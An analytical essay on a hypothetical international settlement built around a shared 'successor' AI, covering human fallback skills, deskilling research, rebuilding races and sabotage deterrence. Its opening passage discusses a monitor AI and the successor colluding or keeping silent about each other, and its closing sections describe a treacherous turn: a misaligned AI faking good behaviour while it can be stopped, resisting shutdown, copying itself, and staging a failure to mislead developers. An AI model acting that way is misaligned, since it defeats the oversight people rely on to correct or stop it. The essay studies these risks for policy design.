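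Two AIs with different goals could still make a deal with each other. Their differences might even make this easier, because they could divide the world between them instead of fighting over the same things, such as a data centre. They would include people in the deal only if one of the AIs cared about people or still needed their help.

However, the AIs would face the commitment problem that Fearon described between states, since either could betray the other once it was strong enough. If they could not read each other's goals, mistrust might stop them from cooperating. Dai proposed building a third agent that both could inspect, which is how the fictional Consensus-1 is created. Systems able to do this would be more dangerous together than today's models, which cannot verify each other this way.

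The parties could make it harder for the monitor and the successor to strike a deal by letting the monitor read the successor's work but not reply. They could also give the monitor a narrow task and replace it often, so that it had little time to build a relationship with the successor. But the two AIs could still cooperate without communicating, if each worked out that the other was hiding something and stayed silent about it.

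## Keeping human expertise and states that can run without AI

If the parties distrust the successor and every AI related to it, people will have to run hospitals, power grids, ministries and armies themselves. If a government cannot manage this, its right to shut the successor down is of little use, because a shutdown would cause a certain disaster to prevent a possible one. A country that can cope without AI for a few months would lose less from a false alarm, so it can act on weaker evidence.

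Human capacity also threatens the other parties less than stored AI does. A nurse who can work out a dose by hand does not help her government win a race to build national AI. Human capacity still makes defection slightly more attractive, because a country that can live without the successor has less to fear from being caught and cut off. In the earlier payoff model, with p = 0.1 and f = 0.5, if manual capacity raises the value of life after a successful fallback from 60 to 75 and the payoff of a failed defection from 10 to 20, defection becomes worthwhile once its chance of success is above 0.57 instead of 0.59. A national reserve would probably have the same effect and would also make defection more likely to succeed. Armies are a harder case, because if one army could fight without the successor and its rival's could not, a shutdown would be a good moment to attack.

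A hospital without AI needs doctors who can still read a scan. It also needs paper charts, printed protocols and pumps that work when the network is down. Someone must have the authority to order a treatment that no AI has recommended, and must be used to doing so. A country likewise needs skills, equipment and the authority to decide, and could fail if it lacked any one of them.

### How skills fade

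The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

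The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that adjusting for these differences may not have removed their effect, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could explain part of the result.

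A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent after they lost it. For inexperienced doctors the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, and the difference between the first and last periods was not significant. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

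The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. If so, doctors in a country that shut down its AI could recover their skills, though patients would still be at risk in the first weeks. The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves throughout, so neither study can show what happens to a profession that has handed the whole task to a machine for ten years.

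In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still handle the controls fairly well, but they were much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. When the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, which suggests that people who watch a machine keep their skills only if they keep following the work.

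Physical skills fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. In 2009, Air France flight 447 stalled and fell into the Atlantic after faulty airspeed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect and the crew had to fly manually. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that investigators listed the lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes.

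People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. According to Anthropic, which published the research, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Engineers would need that skill to check the successor's code.

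In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant for about 15 minutes. On three final problems without help, those who had used the assistant got 71 per cent right and the others 77 per cent. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for answers. They scored 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these groups may explain part of the gap.

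The effect may also show up outside the laboratory. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from a mathematics platform to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they cannot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 per cent.

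*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), however, describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mostly among people who had asked it to explain things. Fan concludes that no study yet justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trial is still moderately encouraging for the parties, because it suggests that people could keep some of their skills by having the successor explain and check instead of simply answering.

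### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The parties could not preserve human expertise just by filing good manuals. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people have not put into words or diagrams. If design stopped and the designers taught no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to partly reinvent them. They also wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

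The United States later lost some knowledge of this kind. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government decided about a decade later to refurbish the warheads, it found few records of the process, and almost everyone who had run it had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that solving the problem had cost $69 million, and the programme fell at least a year behind.

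Even after engineers had rebuilt the process, the new material was sometimes faulty. Los Alamos eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients but was removed by modern purification. The original workers had not known this, so they could not have written it down. A hospital or power company that documented all its old procedures could have similar gaps in its records and would find them only by using the procedures.

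Practice is sometimes impossible. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) described American weapons laboratories trying to train new scientists to maintain nuclear weapons they could not test. After nuclear testing ended, even replacing the epoxy in an ageing weapon could leave a design team unsure whether the weapon would still work. Running a hospital without AI is much easier to rehearse, because staff can go back to using the successor AI if a drill fails, provided it is still available.

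### Backups that people have kept on purpose

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in the late 1990s and brought back a few hours of it in 2015, because an enemy can jam satellite signals. Restarting was easy because the method needs only a sextant, a clock and printed tables, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. But a few hours of lessons are not enough to train a navigator, and a sextant typically fixes a ship's position only to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour in fog.

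Larger backups have been harder to keep. In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a network of land-based radio transmitters that let ships navigate without satellites, to save about $36 million a year. In 2018 Congress called for a land-based backup for satellite timing, subject to funding, but didn't provide the money for years. South Korea, where North Korean jamming repeatedly disrupts ships and aircraft, has worked on modernising its Loran stations. Governments seem more willing to pay for a backup when the main system fails often, but a deceptive successor would avoid the failures that might prompt them to fund one.

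Paper ballots let people check a voting machine as well as replace it. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2009 against the voting machines then in use because ordinary citizens could not verify the essential steps without specialist knowledge. In 2020 the American state of Georgia recounted about five million presidential votes by hand in less than a week and confirmed the result. It could do this because there were paper records of the votes and the counties could find enough people to count them. A government could apply the German court's standard to other vital tasks and keep at least one method for each that its own officials can follow from start to finish.

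After the cyberattacks of 2007, Estonia began planning for the loss of its computer systems. In 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy" there, a server room with legal protections similar to an embassy's. It holds copies of essential records, such as the population and land registers. If someone destroyed the servers in Estonia, the state would still have records of who its citizens were and who owned what. The embassy protects a digital state but does not enable it to work without computers. A foreign copy would not help a party that stored its records in a format only the successor could interpret.

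### Drills, staff and money

Different skills need practice at different intervals. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill at using a defibrillator and keeping a patient's airway open declines within four to six months of training, and skill at keyhole surgery within six to eight. An annual exercise would therefore be too rare for emergency staff. To be useful, drills would also need to vary and sometimes come as a surprise. Pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues who had practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the others when the instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

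Drills also have to take place without AI, because results achieved with it are misleading. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Forecasts based on the assisted period overestimated how well those who had asked for help would do alone. Examinations without AI could also help governments choose emergency staff. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found that those who showed signs of heavy reliance on AI generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of programmers linked to the teams of two major contests, probably because qualifying for these contests selects people who still have the skill.

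*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how American aviation regulators already require airlines to maintain their pilots' manual flying skills and their ability to notice when automation has failed. Airlines would save money without this requirement.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clinical staff who each work one day in 20 without AI and get half as much done on those days. The hospital would lose 2.5 per cent of its output, equal to the work of 25 people. It would also have to pay for paper supplies, older equipment and people who can repair it. Doing this across a whole economy would be expensive, so governments would probably limit it to essential services. They could also keep a smaller group of staff in practice, but that group would have to train everyone else during the emergency.

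### The authority to decide

People can keep the legal power to decide long after they have stopped using it. If ministers accept the successor's advice every time, their officials will forget how to prepare a budget or question a military plan, and voters may come to regard rejecting the advice as reckless. An order to shut the successor down would then be the government's first major decision in years to go against that advice.

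*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader version of this worry. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and people lose both their income and their means of protest. Competition makes this process hard to stop, because an organisation that insists on slower human decisions falls behind. Losses in one area also spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on human workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence in this way without any AI seizing power or suddenly becoming much more capable.

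Governments that live on oil instead of taxes are a rough analogy, since many of them give their citizens little say, though scholars dispute how far oil is the cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that several scenarios in which humans gradually lose power assume uninterrupted AI progress. A society in serious disorder might not keep building chip factories. Another reply is that people who see their influence shrinking will vote for limits while they still can, and that an aligned AI would warn them. Kulveit and colleagues' case is therefore weaker as a forecast than as a description of incentives.

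Those incentives matter to a settlement even if the successor is sound. Relying on the successor would be cheap and pleasant, and the human alternative would look more wasteful with every year of good service. The parties would then dismantle this fallback themselves, without any sabotage by the successor.

Governments could slow the loss of human expertise by having people make some real decisions alone. A ministry might prepare one region's budget each year without AI, or a general staff might write its own plan before reading the successor's. The results would often be worse, and the people affected might reasonably complain. Asking officials to record their own judgement before they see the successor's advice would do less harm and still keep them in practice.

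### Who would keep paying

The payoff model gives a rough idea of how long a government would bear the cost. If manual capacity raises the value of life after a successful fallback from 60 to 75, it is worth

15 × p × f

to its owner. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.5, this comes to 0.75. If upkeep costs 0.5, the government should pay as long as it thinks the chance of misalignment is above about 7 per cent. A decade without trouble could easily bring its estimate below that. A deceptive successor would have produced the same quiet decade, so the capacity could disappear without the danger having fallen at all.

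Rivalry adds to the pressure to drop manual systems. If maintaining them slows one party's growth from 5 to 4.8 per cent a year, after 20 years its economy would be about 4 per cent smaller than that of an otherwise identical rival that had dropped them. Part of the benefit would also go to others, because a party that can manage without the successor is more willing to agree to a shutdown that protects everyone. If a full shutdown needs both parties' consent, the less prepared party can block it, and the other will have paid for a capacity it cannot use when it wants to.

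The settlement could require every party to maintain a minimum ability to run without the successor. Compliance would be easier to check than the size of a secret reserve, since foreign inspectors could watch a city's hospitals and water supply run for two days without the successor. A party that failed could lose its veto over a shutdown until it passed, which would give it a reason to prepare. Great powers might refuse to accept such a rule, however. Inspectors would also have to check that the successor was not secretly helping, because a staged drill would benefit both a government trying to save money and a successor trying to stay in use.

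### Whether to keep people who can build AI

Experts in building AI are the most useful people to keep, because they could interpret tests of the successor, run a common reserve and explain the evidence to governments. They are also the most likely to alarm the other parties, because they could help their own country rebuild national AI.

Arms control experts usually want this kind of knowledge to disappear. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. By that standard, letting AI engineers retire without training replacements would strengthen the settlement, since a defector would have to rediscover much of what they knew. But the parties would have nobody who could tell whether the successor's account of its own workings was true. This trade-off is smaller in nuclear disarmament,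 because nobody has to supervise a warhead after it is dismantled.

The parties might try to keep people who can test and stop an AI while letting the ability to train a powerful one lapse, but the two skills overlap too much to separate cleanly. Engineers learn much of what they know about how training goes wrong by training models themselves. As a compromise, experts could train small models in shared institutes, where colleagues from rival countries could see their work. They would keep some practical judgement without producing anything dangerous. However, some faults may appear only in very large systems, and experts who had never trained one might not recognise them.

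## Rebuilding national AI and the race it could start

A party might use its remaining experts to rebuild national AI because the successor had failed and an old reserve model could not do enough, or because it wanted to defect. In either case, the other parties would want to know how soon it could finish.

### What rebuilding needs

| Ingredient | What dismantling can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
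| Chips | Inspectors can count them and destroy them | Hidden stocks, and the chips that run the successor |
| Power | Very little | Power stations and grid connections, which the successor needs too |
| Weights | The parties can delete every copy they know of | Any copy that someone has hidden |
| Algorithms | The parties can restrict new research | Published papers and what engineers remember |
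| People | The parties can stop training new experts | Those who oversee the successor |

Chips are the easiest of these to control. Astral Codex Ten notes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips. The chips also need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks data-centre construction using satellite images and permits. In late 2025 it estimated that sites drawing a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, take between about one and four years to build. The fastest case Finke found took about four months. A party starting with an empty field would therefore need at least several months, and probably more than a year for a very large site.

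If a party seized the successor's data centres on its territory and loaded a model it had hidden, it could cut the time needed to rebuild its national AI from years to days. Chips that stop working without "continue" messages from every party would prevent this, unless the party had found a way around the check. Securing the successor's chips is therefore at least as important as securing the ones the parties dismantle.

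Weights are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors can watch a government delete its copies but cannot confirm that no others exist.

Algorithms are harder still, because ideas can't be dismantled, but the parties could slow the discovery of new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. Online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan raised a weakness in joint control of research. If researchers found a way to run a superintelligence on very little hardware and both governments knew of it, each could do so without the other noticing. The agreement would then last only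 as long as each government feared misalignment enough to refrain on its own.

Expertise fades, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued about weapons design, but this takes a generation, so in a settlement's first ten years it would add little to the time needed to rebuild national AI.

### The lead that a secret rebuilder gains

Suppose one party starts rebuilding in secret. The others discover this after the detection lag, and a rival then starts a project of its own. The first party finishes after its own rebuild time, and the rival finishes after the detection lag plus its own. The first party's lead is the difference:

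lead = detection lag + rival's rebuild time − own rebuild time

The table gives invented cases, with times in months. The last column shows how long the others have to respond between discovering the project and its completion.

| Detection lag | Own rebuild time | Rival's rebuild time | Lead | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
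| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If two parties need the same time to rebuild their national AIs, the one that secretly starts first leads by however long its rival takes to detect the cheating. If the cheating party needs six months to rebuild and its rival needs ten, a two-month detection lag gives it a six-month lead, four months of which come from the faster rebuild time it already had when it signed. A party that rebuilds so slowly that it would lose the race despite starting first has no reason to cheat.

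The last case gives the same lead as the first, but the other parties have one month to respond instead of eight. Long rebuild times leave them more time to negotiate, impose sanctions or interfere with the project, but do not reduce the lead. If a party could rebuild faster than the others could detect the work, they would learn of its national AI only after it was running.

The formula holds only if the rival starts on the day it discovers the project. If the rival spent a month arguing over the evidence, the other side's lead would grow by a month. A careful cheat could also start with work that is hard to detect, such as designing the model, and wait until the end to fill a data centre with chips, which is easier to spot. Inspectors might then discover the project eight months into a ten-month schedule.

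### Dry tinder

Whether a two-month lead is dangerous depends on what a party can do with it. Forethought's post on *AI 2040* says that the compute accumulated under that plan would fuel an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The speculative rule used earlier to size the reserve assumes that an explosion runs five times faster for each tenfold rise in compute. Under that rule, a hundredfold rise would make it 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks.

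If two parties need equal time to rebuild but one starts two months after the other, the danger depends on how long an intelligence explosion lasts. If it lasts a year, the leader is a sixth of the way through when its rival starts, and the rival can still hope to catch up or bargain. If it lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than six weeks before the rival starts. A treaty could therefore be safe in its first year and very dangerous in its tenth, with no change in its terms or inspectors, simply because the parties kept adding chips for the successor to run on.

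Techniques can accumulate as well. Under *AI 2040*, companies publish their new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could adopt all the banned ones almost immediately. A settlement might accumulate even more techniques, since the successor would presumably make discoveries about AI that would help anyone rebuilding.

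How much this matters depends partly on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, building up compute creates a new danger.

One reader of Forethought's post objected that compute cannot shorten everything. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips will not make that week pass faster. Another argued that current models acquire deep new skills only through retraining, which is slow however quickly they generate ideas. The size of this effect is easy to work out for invented cases. If 10 per cent of a year's work cannot be speeded up and the rest runs 25 times faster, the explosion takes

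(0.1 + 0.9 / 25) × 365 ≈ 50 days

A two-month lead would still be long enough. Nobody knows the true fixed share, but if it is 30 per cent, the explosion would take about 120 days and the rival would have time to react.

#### Limiting hardware instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite of the plan's approach, with governments banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. It favours this mainly because the choice is easier to reverse. If software progress turned out to be the more dangerous route, governments could add hardware later, but few would agree to destroy valuable data centres they had built.

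The AI Futures Project prefers to let compute grow because inspectors can find and guard chips, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as large models whose written reasoning people can follow. The project accepts that the accumulated compute is dangerous and relies on mutually assured compute destruction to remove it if the deal fails. Forethought concedes that scaling through compute is probably safer for alignment and is unsure which approach is better overall. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had helped to produce the scenario favoured heavy limits on the supply of compute, which he thought could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another commenter replied that this variant was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one.

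Parties to a settlement would face the same choice when deciding how large the successor may become. They would want its reasoning to be readable, which takes more compute, but each data centre they added could also be seized. Capping the successor's compute seems the better starting point, since they have no rival to outpace and could raise the cap later.

### The nuclear debate over rearmament

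Nuclear strategists have argued since the early Cold War about what would happen if states gave up their bombs but remembered how to make them. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell proposed that states abolish their nuclear weapons but stay ready to rebuild them, so an aggressor would know that its victim could soon have bombs too. His plan also allowed defences against a small hidden arsenal. The ability to rearm would then deter attack much as the weapons had.

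The political scientist Michael Mazarr developed a less complete version in the 1990s, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would ban assembled weapons and store the parts separately. They could reassemble them if another state cheated, but nobody could launch one by accident or in the first hours of a crisis.

In *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling warned that after nuclear disarmament, a dozen countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and would have already picked targets for first strikes on each other's nuclear facilities. A state that got the first few bombs could coerce the rest or attack before they caught up, so any serious crisis would set off a rush to rearm. Schelling had raised the underlying problem in 1962, when he argued that disarmament changes military potential without eliminating it, so its designers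 have to consider who would win a race to rearm.

Charles Glaser reached a similar conclusion in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). He feared that states in a crisis would rush to rearm because coming second could be disastrous. He also doubted that disarmament would help much where it was feasible, since states on good enough terms to disarm safely would have little to fear from each other's arsenals.

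Both sides can be right under different conditions. If states need about the same time to rearm and can see each other start, starting early gains very little, and the certainty of a response deters them from trying, as Schell and Mazarr hoped. If one state can rearm much faster or in secret, each has reason to fear being second, as Schelling and Glaser warned. Long rebuild times give governments time to talk before anyone is armed, but they turn a small difference in speed into a large lead. A state that is 10 per cent faster gains a day on a ten-day schedule and a month on a ten-month one. A state whose deterrent takes years to return may also be open to conventional attack until then. Mazarr's virtual arsenals avoid this problem because they can be reassembled quickly, but that also makes a rush to rearm easier.

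Schell's argument about bombs is less reassuring when applied to AI. A state that rearms a month after its rival can still retaliate if its factories have survived, but if a party finishes its national AI a month late, the rival's AI may already have disabled its networks. The nuclear weapons that the parties kept might still deter a party that rebuilds.

### Fear of moving second

A race can start even if neither party wants to win one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each party would rather keep the settlement than dominate the other. In the earlier payoff model, by contrast, a successful defector got the highest payoff.

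| A party's choice | Rival holds back, successor works | Rival holds back, successor has failed | Rival rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Rebuild | 80 | 80 | 50 |

While the successor works, a party that trusts its rival does best by holding back. But holding back is risky, because a party that does so while its rival rebuilds gets only 10. If x is the chance that the rival is rebuilding, the party should hold back as long as

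100(1 − x) + 10x > 80(1 − x) + 50x

This is true while x is below one third. A party that puts x at 40 per cent will rebuild even though it would prefer that nobody did. If its rival notices and rebuilds too, that will seem to confirm the original suspicion, and both will end up with 50 instead of 100.

The fear of moving second depends mainly on the detection lag, the time a party takes to notice that the other has started rebuilding. With a two-month lag and equal rebuild times, a party finishes two months ahead if it starts first and two months behind if it starts second, a difference of four months, or twice the lag. Unequal rebuild times don't change this difference, because they shift both outcomes by the same amount. Faster detection therefore reduces the fear more directly than changes to the parties' stocks of chips.

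The parties also need to know each other's rebuild times. Suppose both need ten months but each believes the other needs only six. Each will expect to be six months behind if it waits, when the real gap would be two months. Foreign inspectors who could see what each side had kept might prevent this mistake, but each side could also use their reports to decide what to attack.

#### After a real failure

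If the successor fails and the parties switch it off, the value of holding back together drops from 100 to 60, because nobody has advanced AI any longer. In the table, rebuilding then becomes each party's better choice whatever its rival does, so both rebuild and get 50 instead of the 60 they would have got by both waiting. Reassurance could have prevented the race while the successor worked, but after the shutdown the parties would also need a way to punish rebuilding or make waiting more attractive.

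If the successor had helped monitor compliance, losing it would lengthen the detection lag. If the lag rose from two months to five, the gap between starting first and starting second would grow from four months to ten. The successor's data centres would also be idle, and someone could put their chips to another use. Governments would have an honest reason to rebuild, so starting a project would no longer be evidence of bad faith.

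Countries rebuilding their own AI would be working in a hurry, perhaps with the same methods that had just produced a misaligned system. A country that took more care might lose the lead it was trying to protect. The race could produce a second misaligned AI before anyone had worked out what went wrong with the first.

The parties could agree beforehand on how to rebuild after a confirmed failure. For example, they could all start on the same day, allow inspectors at every site, and limit how many chips each party may switch on per month for the first six months. A party that followed this timetable would have less to fear from the others. The timetable would still fail if a party had secretly started early, and after a disaster, governments might assume that one had.

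### How likely the AI Futures Project thinks a collapse is

One of the *AI 2040* plan's creators at the AI Futures Project reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown of this kind has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading within ten years. Friedman cites the figure as roughly 48 per cent in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same every year, a 50 per cent chance over ten years would mean a chance of nearly 7 per cent each year and 75 per cent over twenty years.

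The same creator puts the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 per cent. He thinks this would be slightly worse than an open breakdown, but considers breakdown the bigger danger because it is much more likely. Another member of the team gives about a 10 per cent chance to a narrower event, in which a covert project builds AI better than the best human experts before 2040 without being caught.

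These estimates are judgements by the people who designed the plan, informed by models but not by any record of similar agreements, and they may be too low. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on verification has not started or is behind schedule. He also argues that verification can show whether a state has broken its obligations but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting them as its leaders and relative power change.

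The figures may also not apply to a settlement with a shared successor. Parties that had dismantled their national AI would find it harder to leave, which should make sudden collapse less likely while the successor worked. But if the successor failed, the settlement could end for everyone at once. *AI 2040* doesn't include this risk because it has no shared system.

The size of a secret project matters as well as its likelihood. A third member of the team gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and a similar American one might divert about the same. By the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion on that share would take about 40 times as long as one using all the world's compute. If the latter would take four days, as in the earlier reserve example, the former would take about 160 days. Inspectors with a two-month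 lag would then have time to find the project.

This protection would disappear if the hidden stock grew with the total. After the plan's 10,000-fold growth, 0.5 per cent of the world's compute would be 50 times the world's entire compute at the start. The team expects a covert project to have far less, about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. A party would have to collect most of these chips before inspections began, so an accurate count at signing would be especially valuable.

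### Sabotage as a deterrent

The other parties could also try to stop a party that is rebuilding its own AI by sabotaging the project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a general form of this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The sabotage could range from quietly corrupting a training run to attacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that such projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that this threat already shapes relations between the leading AI powers.

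Under a settlement, sabotage would lengthen the rebuilder's own time and so reduce its lead:

lead = detection lag + rival's rebuild time − own rebuild time − delay from sabotage

If one party starts rebuilding its national AI two months before its rivals discover this and start their own, and all need the same time to rebuild, a two-month delay removes its whole lead. If it needs six months and its rivals need ten, sabotage has to delay it by six months, and the rivals have only four months after discovery to carry it out. Equal rebuild times would therefore make modest sabotage sufficient, and the parties might never have to consider bombing.

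Mazarr, who had defended virtual arsenals, was among the critics of the new proposal. He and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following this strategy would have to strike first, based on its own judgement of what a rival was about to build. They also doubted that sabotage would reliably work or stay limited. A government that expected sabotage could spread its chips over many sites or bury them, and an attack on another great power's territory might start the war the strategy was meant to prevent.

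Friedman makes a related objection to mutually assured compute destruction. If data centres are deliberately easy to destroy, a rival might be tempted to attack first or seize them, and a false alarm could get them destroyed quickly. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike do not create this pressure, because their owner can wait before responding. His criticism also applies to sabotage if the sabotage depends on keeping everyone's data centres vulnerable.

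A state that attacks a rival's AI today has to expect an attack on its own. A party that had kept the settlement would not face that risk, because it would have no national AI to lose. The rebuilder could still retaliate against its hospitals, power grids and share of the successor's data centres.

The parties could also make the threat of interference lawful and explicit. *Article XV* of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets states withdraw, but they remain subject to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that they are working towards superintelligence. A similar clause in a settlement would prevent a party from escaping interference by withdrawing. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as credible evidence. After a real failure, possible evidence would be common, because a country rebuilding its AI to keep hospitals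 running would buy chips, hire engineers and train models, just as a country trying to win the race would.

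## Whether any fallback can work against a superintelligent successor

The main obstacles to the fallbacks described so far are people, such as rival governments, opportunists and hesitant officials. A misaligned successor far more intelligent than any of them would be much harder to overcome, and some researchers argue that it would make every fallback useless before anyone tried to use it. If they are right, the parties would pay for reserves and drills, and accept the temptation to defect, without getting any protection.

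### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how an AI's good behaviour could mislead the people who rely on it. In his story, AI systems such as driverless vehicles cause fewer accidents as they get smarter over many years, and people conclude that more intelligence means more safety. Developers then test a far more capable system in isolation, find it cooperative and release it. But a weak AI with unwanted goals has reason to cooperate only while people can switch it off. Bostrom called the change from cooperating to pursuing its own goals the treacherous turn. A smarter AI would also hide its goals better before that turn, so its record could keep improving while the danger grew.

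*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes two abilities that change an AI's incentives: taking by force what it used to get by trading with others, and resisting attempts to shut it down or change its goals. A successor that ran the parties' networks and power grids might be able to resist a shutdown long before it could seize everything it wanted, which would let it wait safely in the meantime.

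An AI might even accept being switched off if it expected its developers to give its replacement a similar goal. Bostrom imagined such an AI malfunctioning in a way that seemed to teach its developers something, so that they would trust the next system more. The parties could raise the alarm, shut the successor down and build another, believing that their fallbacks had worked, and end up with a second successor that had the same fault.

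Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the book offers one detailed story of how this might happen, only as an example. The Spectator reports that they answer the idea of pulling the plug by saying the AI could first copy itself everywhere. Yudkowsky had already argued in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that people normally learn from failed attempts but would not survive a failed first attempt at superintelligence.

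Applied to a settlement, the argument has five premises:

1. The successor is misaligned.
2. It is far more capable than the people who would have to stop it.
3. It knows which fallbacks exist and how they work.
4. It behaves well for as long as any of them could threaten it.
5. By the time it stops behaving well, it controls the people and machines that would carry them out.

If all five are true, the parties will see no reason to use a fallback while it would still work.

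Fallbacks are needed only if the successor is misaligned, so the case against them can assume misalignment, even though it is far from certain. The MIRI proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A Lawfare review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares calls its thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Fallbacks could affect the answers to the last two.

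### The last month of control in *AI 2027*

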